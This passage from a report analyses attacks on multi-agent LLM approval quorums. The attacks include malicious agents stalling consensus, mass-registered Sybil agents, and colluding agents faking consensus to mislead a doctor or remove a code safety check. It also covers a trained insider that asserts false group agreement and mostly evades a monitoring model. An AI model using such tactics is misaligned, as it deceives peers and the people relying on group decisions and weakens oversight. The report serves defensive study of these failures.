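Groups of language models can fail to reach a threshold even when no agent withholds a vote. Berdoz and colleagues designed a game in which each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent sends all the others a proposed number and a short justification, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. An agreement is valid only if every honest agent holds the same number and at least one of them started with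 it. The agents have no stake in which number wins.

The 41.6% success rate without attackers was an average across group sizes, with groups of four succeeding in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, reached valid agreement in 75.4% of runs when the prompt didn't mention attackers. When the prompt warned that malicious agents might be present, it succeeded in 59.1% and took twice as long, even though there were no attackers. An attacker might therefore be able to slow a group just by spreading a rumour that one of its members is compromised.

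Berdoz and colleagues added one to four attackers to groups of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. They told the attackers to keep the honest agents apart while seeming cooperative, and advised them that voting to continue was usually best. A single attacker made the success rate collapse. Nearly all the damage came from runs that timed out, and the attackers rarely got a group to stop without a valid agreement.

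The attackers' withheld votes can't explain all of this. With two attackers, the group has ten members and needs seven votes to stop, like the company's panel, and the eight honest agents can supply them alone. With one attacker, six of the eight are enough. The honest agents in the failed runs must have either kept proposing different numbers or failed to recognise that they agreed. Three or four attackers affect the result more directly by withholding their votes, because all eight honest agents must then vote to stop and one hesitant agent can keep the game going.

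A stronger attacker could do more than the ones tested. They all followed the same basic strategy, had to send the same message to everyone, and couldn't forge an identity or block a message. But both models were small and came from one family, and stronger honest agents might resist better. The sample is also small. Berdoz and colleagues give 25 runs per setting, which would total 300 for their twelve attacker-free settings, but they report 600.

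Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, saw similar failures in groups with 15 honest agents, using an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. Agreement often failed even when there were few enough attackers that a suitable algorithm could in theory have guaranteed it. They then added a filter that discarded the highest and lowest proposals before each agent chose its next number, as many from each end as there were attackers. With two attackers, agreement rose from one run in ten to all ten. The filter also worked when they set it for six attackers but included only two or four.

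That attack was easy to filter because the attackers pushed towards the ends of the range and didn't know about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker who proposed numbers within the honest range could get past it. The method would also need adapting for a panel that approves software, since a vote to approve or reject has no extreme values to remove.

Newer models do much better on some tasks. *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) tested three GPT-5.6 models and three Claude 5.5 models on a staffing problem in which each of four agents held one relevant fact. A run succeeded if the group's median answer was nearly right and its members nearly agreed. When the agents could explain their estimates, five of the six models succeeded in at least 39 of 40 runs, and the sixth, Claude Haiku, succeeded in 21. When they could send only numbers, Claude Opus succeeded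 in 8 runs and the other five models never did. An attacker who strips the explanations from messages might therefore prevent agreement without blocking any votes.

The improvement depended heavily on the task. In a second problem, six agents had to notice that two facts described the same contract and that another contract had been cancelled. Even with explanations, each GPT-5.6 model succeeded in at most 5 of 40 runs, while Claude Sonnet succeeded in all 40. Gao included no attackers and never asked the agents to agree, so the experiment doesn't show whether these models would still fail Berdoz and colleagues' game.

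Gao also removed an agent partway through some discussions without telling the others. When that agent had been explaining its estimates, the remaining agents succeeded in 41 of 48 runs, compared with 43 of 48 when no agent was removed. When it had been sending only numbers, they succeeded in 20 of 48. These figures are rough because each combination of model and problem was run only once, but they suggest that cutting off a supporter does the most harm before it has shared what it knows.

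### What happens when no quorum forms

An attacker's gain from blocking a decision depends on what the company does next. If the company rejects proposals that lack enough support, the release doesn't go out, and anyone who wants the system to stay as it is can succeed by stalling until the deadline. Refusing by default is sensible for a proposal to delete backups but risky for a security fix, because it leaves the vulnerability in place.

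If the default is to proceed, the attacker targets doubters instead of supporters. Suppose a release goes out unless seven of the ten agents reject it in time. An attacker who silences any four agents can then push through any release, even if the other six reject it. Under the original rule, the attacker would need seven compromised approvals to guarantee that.

Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues tested a milder alternative called a rejection quorum, under which a set number of votes against a proposal blocks it, and otherwise the majority decides. It gave opponents a reason to take part, and their turnout rose from 46% to 61% when they expected to be in a narrow minority. If all ten agents vote, letting four rejections stop a release gives the same result as requiring seven approvals. When supporters fall silent, the rejection rule can pass a good release that the approval rule would block,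 but when doubters fall silent, it can also pass a bad one that the approval rule would stop.

Escalating a blocked decision makes whoever receives it a target. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes prompts for a setup in which a judge model declares consensus only if all the agents' answers mean the same thing. Otherwise, another model, the moderator, reads the answers from every round and picks the most likely one. A single compromised agent can therefore move the decision from the group to the moderator by continuing to disagree, and the moderator will read whatever that agent has written.

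*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) describes a system that reports when a debate has not reached consensus and passes individual high-confidence votes to a human reviewer. A compromised agent can claim high confidence so that the reviewer sees its vote. An attacker could also block many harmless releases so that the reviewer gets used to approving them without looking closely.

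A blocker can also lose if the decision is escalated. Portugal's referendums on legalising abortion in 1998 and February 2007 both failed for lack of a quorum, but Herrera and Mattozzi note that parliament legalised abortion later in 2007.

A group can also replace the proposer, which helps if the proposer caused the delay. The machines in Castro and Liskov's system take turns as leader, and if a request takes too long, they vote to move to the next leader. With ten machines, the change needs seven votes, so four silent machines can block it as well. An attacker who can slow messages might make honest leaders look faulty, so that the group replaces them one after another. To reduce this risk, the system waits longer after each failed change. A compromised leader can also stay in place by working as slowly as the time limit allows.

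Retrying a blocked decision turns the block into a delay. In August 2025, Democrats in the Texas House of Representatives left the state to stop Republicans from redrawing the congressional map. House rules require 100 of the 150 members to be present, and Republicans held only 88 seats, according to CBS News' *Texas House Democrats return to Austin as Republicans resume redistricting effort*. The Democrats couldn't outvote the Republicans, but their absence kept the House from acting for two weeks. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas Democrats return to fight state redistricting* (2025) reports that Governor Greg Abbott said he would keep calling special sessions until they returned. About two dozen came back, which was enough to restore the quorum, and The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the House could now move quickly to adopt the map. A two-week delay in approving a security patch could give an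 attacker enough time to exploit the unpatched server.

The company could also adjust the threshold during the vote, so that a clear early lead settles it. In *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (2026) work out when a group should stop waiting for more votes. The lead needed to stop depends on how many people have voted and how much time is left, and falls to zero at the deadline. They tested a version with a 2% error tolerance on past votes from Polkadot, a blockchain network whose token holders vote on proposals. It would have settled the median vote on day 11 of 28, 15 days sooner than the existing rule, and fewer than 2% of results would have differed from the existing rule's outcome at the deadline.

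Deciding early leaves less time for an attack, but the calculation assumes that when people vote is unrelated to how they vote. If an attacker delays only supporters, the early votes make the proposal look less popular than it is, and the rule may reject it before the supporters' votes arrive. Rules that penalise lateness have a similar weakness. Bhatt and colleagues mention that Arbitrum, another blockchain network, reduces the weight of late votes in its Security Council elections, down to zero at the deadline. An attacker there can weaken a candidate's support by delaying supporters' votes, even if they all arrive before the deadline.

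## Faking support with controlled votes and persuaded agents

To fake approval of a release, an attacker has to add votes that pass the gate's checks. The flawed release, for example, has four honest approvals and needs three more. The attacker can cast these votes directly by using invented voters or stolen keys, each of which supplies one vote. A compromised agent that can persuade other agents may add several votes.

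### Inventing voters

The counts so far assume a fixed list of voters. If anyone can join the list, one attacker can join it many times, which is called a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur studied this problem in peer-to-peer systems, which are computer networks with no central operator. These systems often give the same job to several computers to limit the harm from one bad machine, but this fails if several of those computers are really one machine using different names. Douceur showed that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. For example, making every newcomer solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation works only if nobody has much more computing power than anyone else and all the newcomers solve it at the same time.

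A company that runs its own ten agents can act as that authority by issuing exactly ten keys. An open pool has no such limit, so the way the company states the threshold matters. Suppose four of the ten honest agents in a pool would approve the flawed release. If the gate requires seven approvals, the attacker needs only three invented agents. If it requires 70% of the pool, each invented agent also raises the requirement by 0.7, so the attacker needs ten to reach 14 out of 20. But a percentage also lets invented agents block decisions. Five that never vote could stop a release that all ten honest agents support, because ten out of fifteen is less than 70%. They would have no effect on a fixed requirement of seven.

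AI agents are easy to invent. ERC-8004 is a standard for public blockchain registries where AI agents can register and receive ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains from the standard's launch in January 2026 to 13 May. More than 170,000 agents had registered by then. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created 48% of the agents, up to 182 at a time. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% of agents had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

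An unused registration may be harmless, but ratings work much like votes. The registry bars owners from rating their own agents, but it checks only their known addresses, so an owner can leave a rating from a new wallet. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the account that first funded it. They flagged reviewers that shared a funder, who made up 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. A shared funder doesn't prove a shared owner, since two strangers may have bought their first coins from the same exchange. However, the largest groups also rated many agents in turn, reusing the same scores and labels, which unconnected reviewers would be unlikely to do.

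An agent's score in the registry's own summary is a plain average of its ratings. According to Xiong and colleagues, the median agent needed one more top rating to reach 90 out of 100. Submitting a rating typically cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median instead of an average, requiring proof of a real transaction, and limiting each funder's influence. Without these changes, a company that chose its reviewers by these scores, or weighted their votes by them, would let strangers buy influence for a few cents.

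### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment, and vote posts up or down, had similar problems after it opened in January 2026. The security company Wiz found a badly configured database that exposed the whole site. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed about 17,000 human owners for 1.5 million registered agents, or roughly 88 each. Anyone could register more with a simple script, because the site didn't limit how fast accounts could be created or check whether an "agent" was an AI. Fortune (2026) gave the same number of owners a few days later, when the site was reporting more than 1.6 million agents.

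Most of these accounts showed little visible activity. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers the site from its launch to 6 October, counts about 185,000 agents that posted or commented, around 12% of those registered, but this excludes any that only voted. Some of the active accounts clearly worked together. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found the same block of code for creating a cryptocurrency token in 2,411 posts under 136 agent names, and attributes much of the site's coordinated activity to a small number of operators. This evidence shows that the site would have done little to stop mass-created accounts from deciding a vote, but it doesn't prove that they ever did.

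Anyone who found Moltbook's exposed database could have posted or voted as any agent on the site without creating new accounts, because it contained a working key for every agent, including the most popular ones. The site fixed this within hours of hearing from Wiz. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes another method, a post that urged agents to run three upvote commands immediately, using their own keys. Any resulting votes would have come from genuine accounts that nobody had broken into. In early February, the site added a test to verify agents, but such a test can't detect whether a genuine agent is voting on someone else's instructions.

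### The Ronin bridge theft

In the March 2022 theft from the Ronin bridge, stolen keys produced a complete false quorum. Ronin is a blockchain that the company Sky Mavis built for its online game Axie Infinity. The bridge holds coins that users have moved from Ethereum and pays them out when enough validators sign a withdrawal. At the time, five of the nine validators had to sign, a (9, 5) quorum.

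Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. According to *Back to Building*, Ronin's account of the theft, the attackers tricked one employee with a targeted phishing message, used that person's access to enter the company's systems, and reached all four validators from there. They still needed one more signature. In November 2021, Axie DAO, which ran another validator, had authorised Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf to help cope with a surge of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. The attackers used it from inside Sky Mavis's systems to obtain the fifth signature.

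On 23 March, they withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC (a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar), together worth more than half a billion dollars. No honest validator had backed the withdrawals, but the bridge accepted them because all five signatures were valid. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis learned of the theft six days later, when a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. The company had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals. The FBI later attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group.

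The attackers needed signatures from five validators, but a single break-in gave them all five, so the bridge was about as safe as if it had needed only one. The ten-agent panel would have the same weakness if the company kept all ten signing keys in one cloud account, or let one administrator restart any agent with a new prompt. To judge how hard a quorum is to fake, the company should count how many separate break-ins it would take to get seven votes. That count should allow for old permissions, even if no one uses them any more.

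Ronin explains that Sky Mavis chose the low threshold of five because some validators fell behind the rest of the network or got stuck. After the theft, the company raised the threshold to eight, three more signatures than the attackers had held. But this made stuck validators a bigger problem, because any two silent validators could now stop all withdrawals, where it had previously taken five. A threshold of six would also have defeated this attack, but it would have let Sky Mavis's own four validators block withdrawals, so an outage at that company could have closed the bridge.

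Ronin blamed the small number of validators and planned to expand to 21 and eventually to more than 100. Concentrated control probably mattered more, because a hundred validators would be no safer than nine if one break-in still reached enough of them to approve a withdrawal.

### How agreement spreads among honest agents

An attacker who can persuade honest agents needs to control fewer votes. Suppose an attacker has compromised one of the ten agents, and four of the nine honest ones have already decided to approve the flawed release. That makes five approvals, two short of the seven needed, so the release fails unless at least two of the other five agents are persuaded. If each had a 20% chance of being persuaded, independently of the others, the release would pass 26% of the time. At 50%, it would pass 81% of the time.

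Persuasion is more dangerous when agents influence one another, because each one that changes its mind makes the proposal look more popular to the rest. In psychology, conformity is the tendency to change an answer because other people give a different one. Conforming can be reasonable for an agent in a debate, since other agents may have noticed something it missed, and agreement among five independent reviewers is good evidence that their conclusion is right. Their agreement is not good evidence if they are repeating one another, but an agent that reads only their messages may be unable to tell whether they are. An attacker can therefore try to fake consensus by having colluding agents endorse each other, or by simply announcing that the group has agreed.

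Honest models already influence one another for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* had three models examine pictures of plants and discuss their diagnoses. It recorded each time a model changed its verdict and cited another model's reasoning as the cause. Grok-4.20-Fast changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases, yet the other two models cited it 446 times as their reason for changing theirs. It was also among the less accurate of the three. An attacker might not need to compromise a panel's most accurate member if a confident, stubborn one has more influence.

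Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *GroupGuard*, measured how much attackers gain by coordinating. Two of the five agents in each group were malicious and had up to three rounds to lead the group to a wrong answer. In some runs, the two attackers each made false claims without reference to the other. In others, they created a false consensus by endorsing each other's claims and challenging anyone who disagreed. Averaged over five sets of 100 questions, the attacks succeeded this often:

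| Model | Two attackers making separate false claims | Two attackers creating a false consensus |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.6% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.4% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 47.4% | 53.6% |

The number of compromised voters was the same in both columns, so counting them would not have revealed the difference. In one example, which resembles the software panel, the attackers wanted to remove a necessary safety check from a piece of code. An honest agent refuted both of them with facts when they gave unrelated arguments, but they won over one of the honest agents when they backed each other up.

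Tao and colleagues also tested two other tactics, in which the attackers either ganged up on one honest agent to discredit it or rejected everything outsiders said. Both worked about as well as false consensus, with average success rates between 43% and 54%. Coordination helped least against the largest model, where false consensus and rejecting outsiders each raised the success rate by six or seven percentage points over separate false claims, and ganging up on one agent raised it by less than one. Three models are too few to tell whether size was the reason.

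Their defence, also called GroupGuard, has an auditing agent record who supports and who challenges whom. If some agents support one another unusually often and attack the same outsiders, the system gives them trick questions to tempt malicious agents into revealing themselves, then cuts off those that fail. With DeepSeek-V3.1, it identified agents correctly 83% of the time under the false-consensus attack, compared with 63% without the trick questions. Cutting off the attackers restored the group's accuracy to 94%. But the system looks for the three patterns of behaviour that the attackers had been told to follow, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might learn to imitate honest agents. Honest agents that agree because they are right also support one another, so a company would need to know how often the system cuts off honest agents by mistake.

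### Four colluding assistants and one doctor

A panel can also advise a single decision-maker instead of voting. In *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025) had four AI assistants advise an AI doctor on 50 questions about common medicines. All four were malicious and recommended the same wrong treatment, citing vague safety concerns and updated protocols. In one example, the correct prescription for high blood pressure was lisinopril, but the assistants recommended hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. The doctor mentioned that lisinopril was the guideline treatment, but took the assistants' repeated agreement as a sign that practice had changed and prescribed hydroxyzine.

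An AI doctor instructed to respect the majority gave a wrong prescription for 98% of the questions. The best evidence that the assistants' agreement caused this comes from smaller trials on single questions, in which Bashir and colleagues varied the number of assistants. With both models tested, Llama-3.3-70B and Grok 4 Fast, the same doctor resisted two colluding assistants but gave in to four or six.

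The other results are harder to interpret. A doctor programmed to accept any recommendation shared by more than three assistants was wrong every time, as its rule guaranteed. A doctor with no instructions about the majority was also wrong on 98% of questions. However, Bashir and colleagues counted any difference from the reference answer as harmful, and this doctor often chose the right drug at the wrong dose. They did not report how well it did without the malicious assistants. In the smaller trials, it failed even with two assistants, though the majority-following doctor had resisted that many, so many of its errors may not have been caused by peer pressure.

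Bashir and colleagues then added a verifier, a separate agent that checked the doctor's decision and could overrule it. With the verifier, all 50 prescriptions were correct. But the verifier worked from the reference answers used to score the test, so a perfect result was almost inevitable. A hospital would have to rely on guidelines that may be incomplete or may not fit the patient. A software company can check some things with automated tests, but it has no answer key for whether a new change is safe. The verifier's position is still worth copying, because it took no part in the discussion and judged the decision against a source that the assistants couldn't alter.

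### One trained insider

In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) found that a single persuasive agent could lower a debating group's accuracy by 10% to 40% and increase agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents, adding rounds or including simple warnings in the prompt did not reliably help. Letting the attacker look up documents could make the attack more effective, because citations made bad arguments seem more credible even when the documents were of little use.

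In *Persuasion from Within* (November 2026), Ju, Sun and colleagues went further by training an insider for the task. The insider joined three honest agents as an ordinary member and, like them, could only send messages and state its own answer. The honest agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, and the insider ran on Qwen3-4B, which is less than half that size.

Ju and colleagues trained a separate model to imitate the honest agents, using transcripts of earlier discussions, and let the insider practise on the imitation. In debates, the insider also used the imitation to choose the most promising of several draft messages. Most of the insider's effect came from this preparation. An untrained model with the same malicious instructions reduced the honest agents' accuracy from 69% to 61%, while the trained insider reduced it to 25%.

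That 25% comes from debates over multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a difult test of knowledge and reasoning. For each question, the insider argued for a wrong answer that Ju and colleagues had picked at random. After three rounds, each of the three honest agents submitted a final answer, and the majority decided the result. The insider's vote didn't count, so the insider could change the result only by persuading the others. In 68.5% of the debates, most of the honest agents adopted the insider's answer and a monitoring model also failed to identify the insider.

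The insider learned to present calculations that appeared to lead to its answer, confidently assert that answer, and claim that the group had already agreed on it. In one example, the agents had to add 1, 2, 3 and 4. All three honest agents began with 10 or a calculation that led to it. The insider wrote out the same addition, gave the total as 12 and declared this the final consensus. One honest agent then switched from 10 to 12, saying it agreed with the insider's calculation.

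In a second test, the agents started at random positions on a line numbered from 0 to 20 and had ten rounds to gather at one point. The honest agents succeeded in 46% of games without an insider and 14% with one. This failure to gather resembles a blocked quorum more than a false one. Much of the damage required no training, since an agent that always moved to the end of the line farthest from the others reduced the success rate to 24%.

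Three of the researchers had tried a simpler version of this attack in May 2026. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same game, with honest agents that ran on GPT-4o. The trained attacker lowered the success rate from 95% to 83%, and an attacker with only a malicious prompt lowered it to 86%. With 500 games per condition, the three-point gap between the two attackers could easily be chance. The May paper also shares much of its wording with the November paper, so it is evidently an earlier version, and the two should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

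### Detecting and resisting the insider

The monitor was another copy of Qwen3.5-9B that read the transcript of each finished debate and could name one agent as the attacker. It identified the trained insider in 13% of debates. The strongest earlier attack that Ju and colleagues tested lowered accuracy to 43%, and the monitor identified that attacker in 59% of debates.

Even the 13% overstates the monitor's usefulness, because the monitor also accused someone in 20.5% of debates that had no attacker. If the company ran 10,000 debates and 100 contained an insider, the monitor would correctly identify about 13 insiders and make about 2,030 false accusations. A larger model might do better, but Ju and colleagues did not test one.

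They tested three existing defences, each of which hides some messages from the honest agents. The first, W-MSR, is related to the filter that Anand and Pappas used, which discards extreme proposals. Debate answers can't be ranked from low to high, so each honest agent instead ignored the dissenting reply whose answer had the least support. Under CP-WBFT, each agent ignored any reply whose author seemed less confident than itself. Confidence was measured from the probabilities the model assigned to its answer, not from the confidence it stated. Under SAC, another model scored the replies for reliability, and each agent could drop one that scored lower than its own.

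Ju and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which changes the honest agents themselves. They collected conversations in which the insider had been at work and generated several possible replies to each. They then trained the agents to prefer replies that matched the answer the same agent had given when no insider was present. The results were:

| Defence | Games won, no insider | Games won, with insider | Debate accuracy, no insider | Debate accuracy, with insider |
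|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 14% | 69% | 25% |
| W-MSR | Not measured | 23% | 68% | 46% |
| CP-WBFT | 72% | 14% | 68% | 32% |
| SAC | 25% | 14% | 68% | 37% |
| Adversarial training | Not tested | Not tested | 71% | 69% |

W-MSR was the most effective of the three filters in both tests, but it still left debate accuracy more than 20 points below normal. It hides only one reply, so it can't hide both the insider and an agent the insider has won over. CP-WBFT helped honest agents gather at one point when there was no insider, but it did not help against the trained insider. SAC made it harder for honest agents to agree even without an attack.

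Adversarial training almost eliminated the damage in debates. It also worked against the strongest earlier attack, which the agents had not seen in training, raising accuracy from 43% to 68%. It's unclear whether the trained agents resist bad arguments in particular or are harder to persuade of anything. Their accuracy without an attacker didn't fall, but agents that ignored one another might score just as well, because Choi and colleagues found that most of the benefit of debate comes from the vote at the end. A better test would give one honest agent a fact that the others lack and check whether they accept its correction.

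None of these defences faced an insider trained against it. Ju and colleagues trained their insider against undefended agents and did not retrain it, which they list as a limitation. A real attacker who knew about the adversarial training could practise against an imitation of the hardened agents, so 69% is probably closer to the best case than to what the company should expect.

### How far the persuasion results carry over

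The debates with the trained insider had at most three honest agents, and two of them made a majority. Ju and colleagues had instructed one of the three to be extremely suggestible, so the insider often needed to persuade only one of the other two. In a ten-agent panel that requires seven approvals, an insider backing a release that no honest agent supports would have to persuade six of the nine honest agents. If each had an independent 50% chance of giving in, the insider would succeed about 25% of the time. With a 20% chance each, the insider would succeed about 0.3% of the time. Real agents would not be independent, and nobody has measured how quickly a false consensus builds in a ten-agent debate.

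The gathering game offers some evidence from larger groups. With four to eight honest agents and a limit of 20 rounds, the insider cut the success rate from 44–56% to 19–23%. When the limit was extended to 50 rounds, more than 60% of the groups under attack still failed. These figures concern preventing agreement, though, and an attacker who can stop eight agents from agreeing can't necessarily lead them all to the same wrong decision.

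The honest models were also weak by current standards, and few frontier models would accept that 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 12. Ju and colleagues required the debating agents to reply in one to three sentences, which left little room to check a calculation. In the gathering game, the insider was the strongest attacker against four of six other models, but against Gemma-3-12B it only reduced the success rate from 94% to 75%, about as much as an untrained attacker did. But the attacker in these experiments was also a small model. A stronger panel might face a stronger insider, and these results don't show which would gain more.

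*Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* gives another reason not to rely on any single percentage. It paired a team leader with a misleading adviser. Whether the leader accepted the wrong answer depended on the wording of its prompt, the task, the number and order of the agents, and even the agents' names.

Ju and colleagues also assumed that the insider knew the honest agents' prompts, but this turned out not to matter much. When they reworded the debate rules in those prompts without retraining the insider, it kept 89% to 94% of its effect. It also lowered accuracy by 38 to 53 percentage points on four sets of questions it had never seen. Access to the agents' past behaviour may be harder for an outsider to get. The insider's training used about 3,000 recorded debates and about 3,000 more with the real agents. A company could make such an attack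 harder by restricting access to its logs and limiting how often any one participant can start a debate. But if the panel uses a publicly available model, an attacker could run a copy and generate the debates privately.

For a yes-or-no approval, the company could have each agent vote before it sees the others' arguments. A compromised agent would then contribute only its own vote. Choi and colleagues' results suggest that voting this way need not make decisions worse. It would do more harm on problems like Gao's staffing task, where each agent held a different fact. For those problems, the agents could first share evidence in a form that others can check, such as a test result or a log entry, and leave out recommendations and any mention of what the group thinks. An attacker could still try to sway several votes at once through misleading content in something all the agents read, such as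 the proposal itself.

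## When honest agents make the same mistake

Agents that vote before they see one another's arguments can't talk each other into an error, but they can still all make the same one. Suppose the ten agents use one shared inventory to look up which servers a release will affect. An attacker edits the inventory to list a production database as a test machine, then proposes a release that wipes the database. Each agent checks the release carefully, draws the conclusion that the evidence supports, and approves, so the attacker gets all ten votes without compromising any of the agents.

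A common-mode error is a mistake that many voters make together because they share a model, prompt, data source or tool. An attacker can cause one, but it can also happen without an attacker, for example if ten copies of one model all overlook the same kind of bug. Either way, f, the number of compromised voters, is zero, so a panel of n voters easily satisfies n ≥ 3f + 1 and still approves a bad release.

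### Why counting votes can't prove a decision right

He and Yu call this the Honest Quorum Problem. In their opening example, an operator requests permission for a deployment account to change a production system that it could previously only inspect. Several AI validators read the same request, policy and evidence. They all follow the voting procedure and approve the request, even though it breaches a boundary that keeps parts of the system separate.

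An epistemic fault is a wrong judgement by a validator that follows the voting procedure. The damage depends on whether several validators err on the same release. For example, if a release needs approval from seven of ten validators, one that approves a bad release does no harm when the other nine reject it. Four that fail to approve a good release will block it, even if each has a different reason. If seven approve the same bad release, it goes out.

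He and Yu prove that no rule based only on signed votes can guarantee a correct decision. The gate could receive exactly the same seven approvals whether the release is safe or has a flaw that all seven agents missed. If it accepts the safe release, it must therefore also accept the flawed one. Requiring all ten approvals doesn't avoid the problem, because ten agents can miss a flaw too. To guarantee anything about correctness, the company needs a trusted check of the release itself, independent evidence that it is safe, or a reliable limit on how many honest agents will approve the same bad release.

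Agreement can be good evidence without being a guarantee. Its strength depends on how often the agents err together, and He and Yu show that copying an agent does not reduce this. Suppose a release needs seven approvals from ten agents, seven of the agents are copies of one model, and there are 1% of bad releases that this model always approves. The copies can reach the threshold alone, so at least 1% of bad releases get through. The same is true with 70 copies in a panel of 100 and a threshold of 70. If ten agents instead each approved 10% of bad releases but erred independently, seven or more would approve only about one bad release in 110,000.

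*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding voters can make a wrong decision more likely when the judges on a panel share blind spots. Suppose an attacker hides a flaw so well that each agent has an 80% chance of approving the release. At least seven of ten agents would approve it 88% of the time, and at least 70 of 100 would approve it more than 99% of the time. A bigger panel gives a more predictable result, which is a disadvantage when most of its members are likely to be wrong.

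### When no threshold works

He and Yu's threshold conditions show how much shared error a panel can withstand. As before, e counts the honest agents likely to approve the same bad release, and u counts those whose votes are likely to be missing when a good release needs them. The threshold must satisfy q > f + e to stop bad releases, q ≤ n − f − u to let good ones pass, and 2q − n > f to prevent a split. The last two conditions can both hold only if n > 3f + 2u. For ten agents, the table gives the largest e that the panel can withstand, with the threshold it needs in brackets:

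| Compromised voters (f) | u = 0 | u = 1 | u = 2 | u = 3 | u = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 (q = 10) | 8 (q = 9) | 7 (q = 8) | 6 (q = 7) | 5 (q = 6) |
| 1 | 7 (q = 9) | 6 (q = 8) | 5 (q = 7) | 4 (q = 6) | No threshold works |
| 2 | 5 (q = 8) | 4 (q = 7) | No threshold works | No threshold works | No threshold works |
| 3 | 3 (q = 7) | No threshold works | No threshold works | No threshold works | No threshold works |

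With one compromised agent and two missing honest votes, a threshold of seven still stops a bad release if five honest agents mistakenly approve it. If a sixth might make the same mistake, the company would need a threshold of at least eight to stop a bad release, but at most seven to be sure of passing a good one. With two compromised agents and two missing honest votes, no threshold works even if the honest agents never approve anything bad, because preventing a split takes a threshold of seven and only six agents can be relied on to approve a good release.

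The corrupted inventory is worse than any case in the table. It can mislead every honest agent, so e equals n − f. No threshold can stop the release, because q would have to be greater than n, the total number of agents.

He and Yu illustrate the possible benefit of diversity with two imaginary panels of seven agents, each with one compromised member. In a panel of identical agents, they suppose that five honest agents might approve the same bad change and two might fail to support a good one. Stopping the bad change would then require a threshold of seven votes, and passing the good one a threshold of four or less, so no threshold does both. In a panel drawn from three model families, only two honest agents approve the bad change and one fails to support the good one, and a threshold of five works. He and Yu made up these figures to show the calculation, so the figures are not evidence that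 mixing models helps this much.

To estimate e for a real panel, the company would give the agents releases it already knows are bad and count how many agents approve each one. But the most dangerous cases are rare. If the company tested 500 bad releases and never saw seven agents approve the same one, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. An average over routine changes is also no longer valid once an attacker can choose cases that fool the panel, as He and Yu point out.

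### How often different models err together

Long before language models, software engineers tried N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately in the hope that their mistakes will differ. A 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed that separately written versions can fail together, as He and Yu recount. Programmers who work apart can't copy one another's mistakes, but they may still get the same difficult part of the task wrong. AI agents can have even more in common, since agents from different companies may share training data, model designs, tools and sources of information.

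Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer, using data from two public leaderboards. The first covered 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the second leaderboard, which covered 349 models and mostly had more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

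Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same underlying design had more errors in common. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for company, design and size where they had the data. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Including both models in a quorum for variety would have added little protection against shared mistakes.

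For votes to approve or reject, the main question is whether agents fail on the same releases, since there is only one wrong way to vote on each. Kohli measured this for the panel of nine judges whose votes were worth about two independent ones. That figure comes from a formula for the effective number of votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The n votes count as n if r is 0 and as one if r is 1. For Kohli's judges, r was 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. At the same correlation, ten judges would also count as about 2.2 votes, and no number of judges could count as more than 2.6. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would count as between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same kinds of questions.

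All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Kohli calculates that the figure would have been about 0.02% if the judges had erred independently. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on questions where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed.

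*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher correlation in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77. By the same formula, the three forecasts were worth about 1.2 independent ones. The study gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, though, since an event that surprises everyone pushes all the errors the same way.

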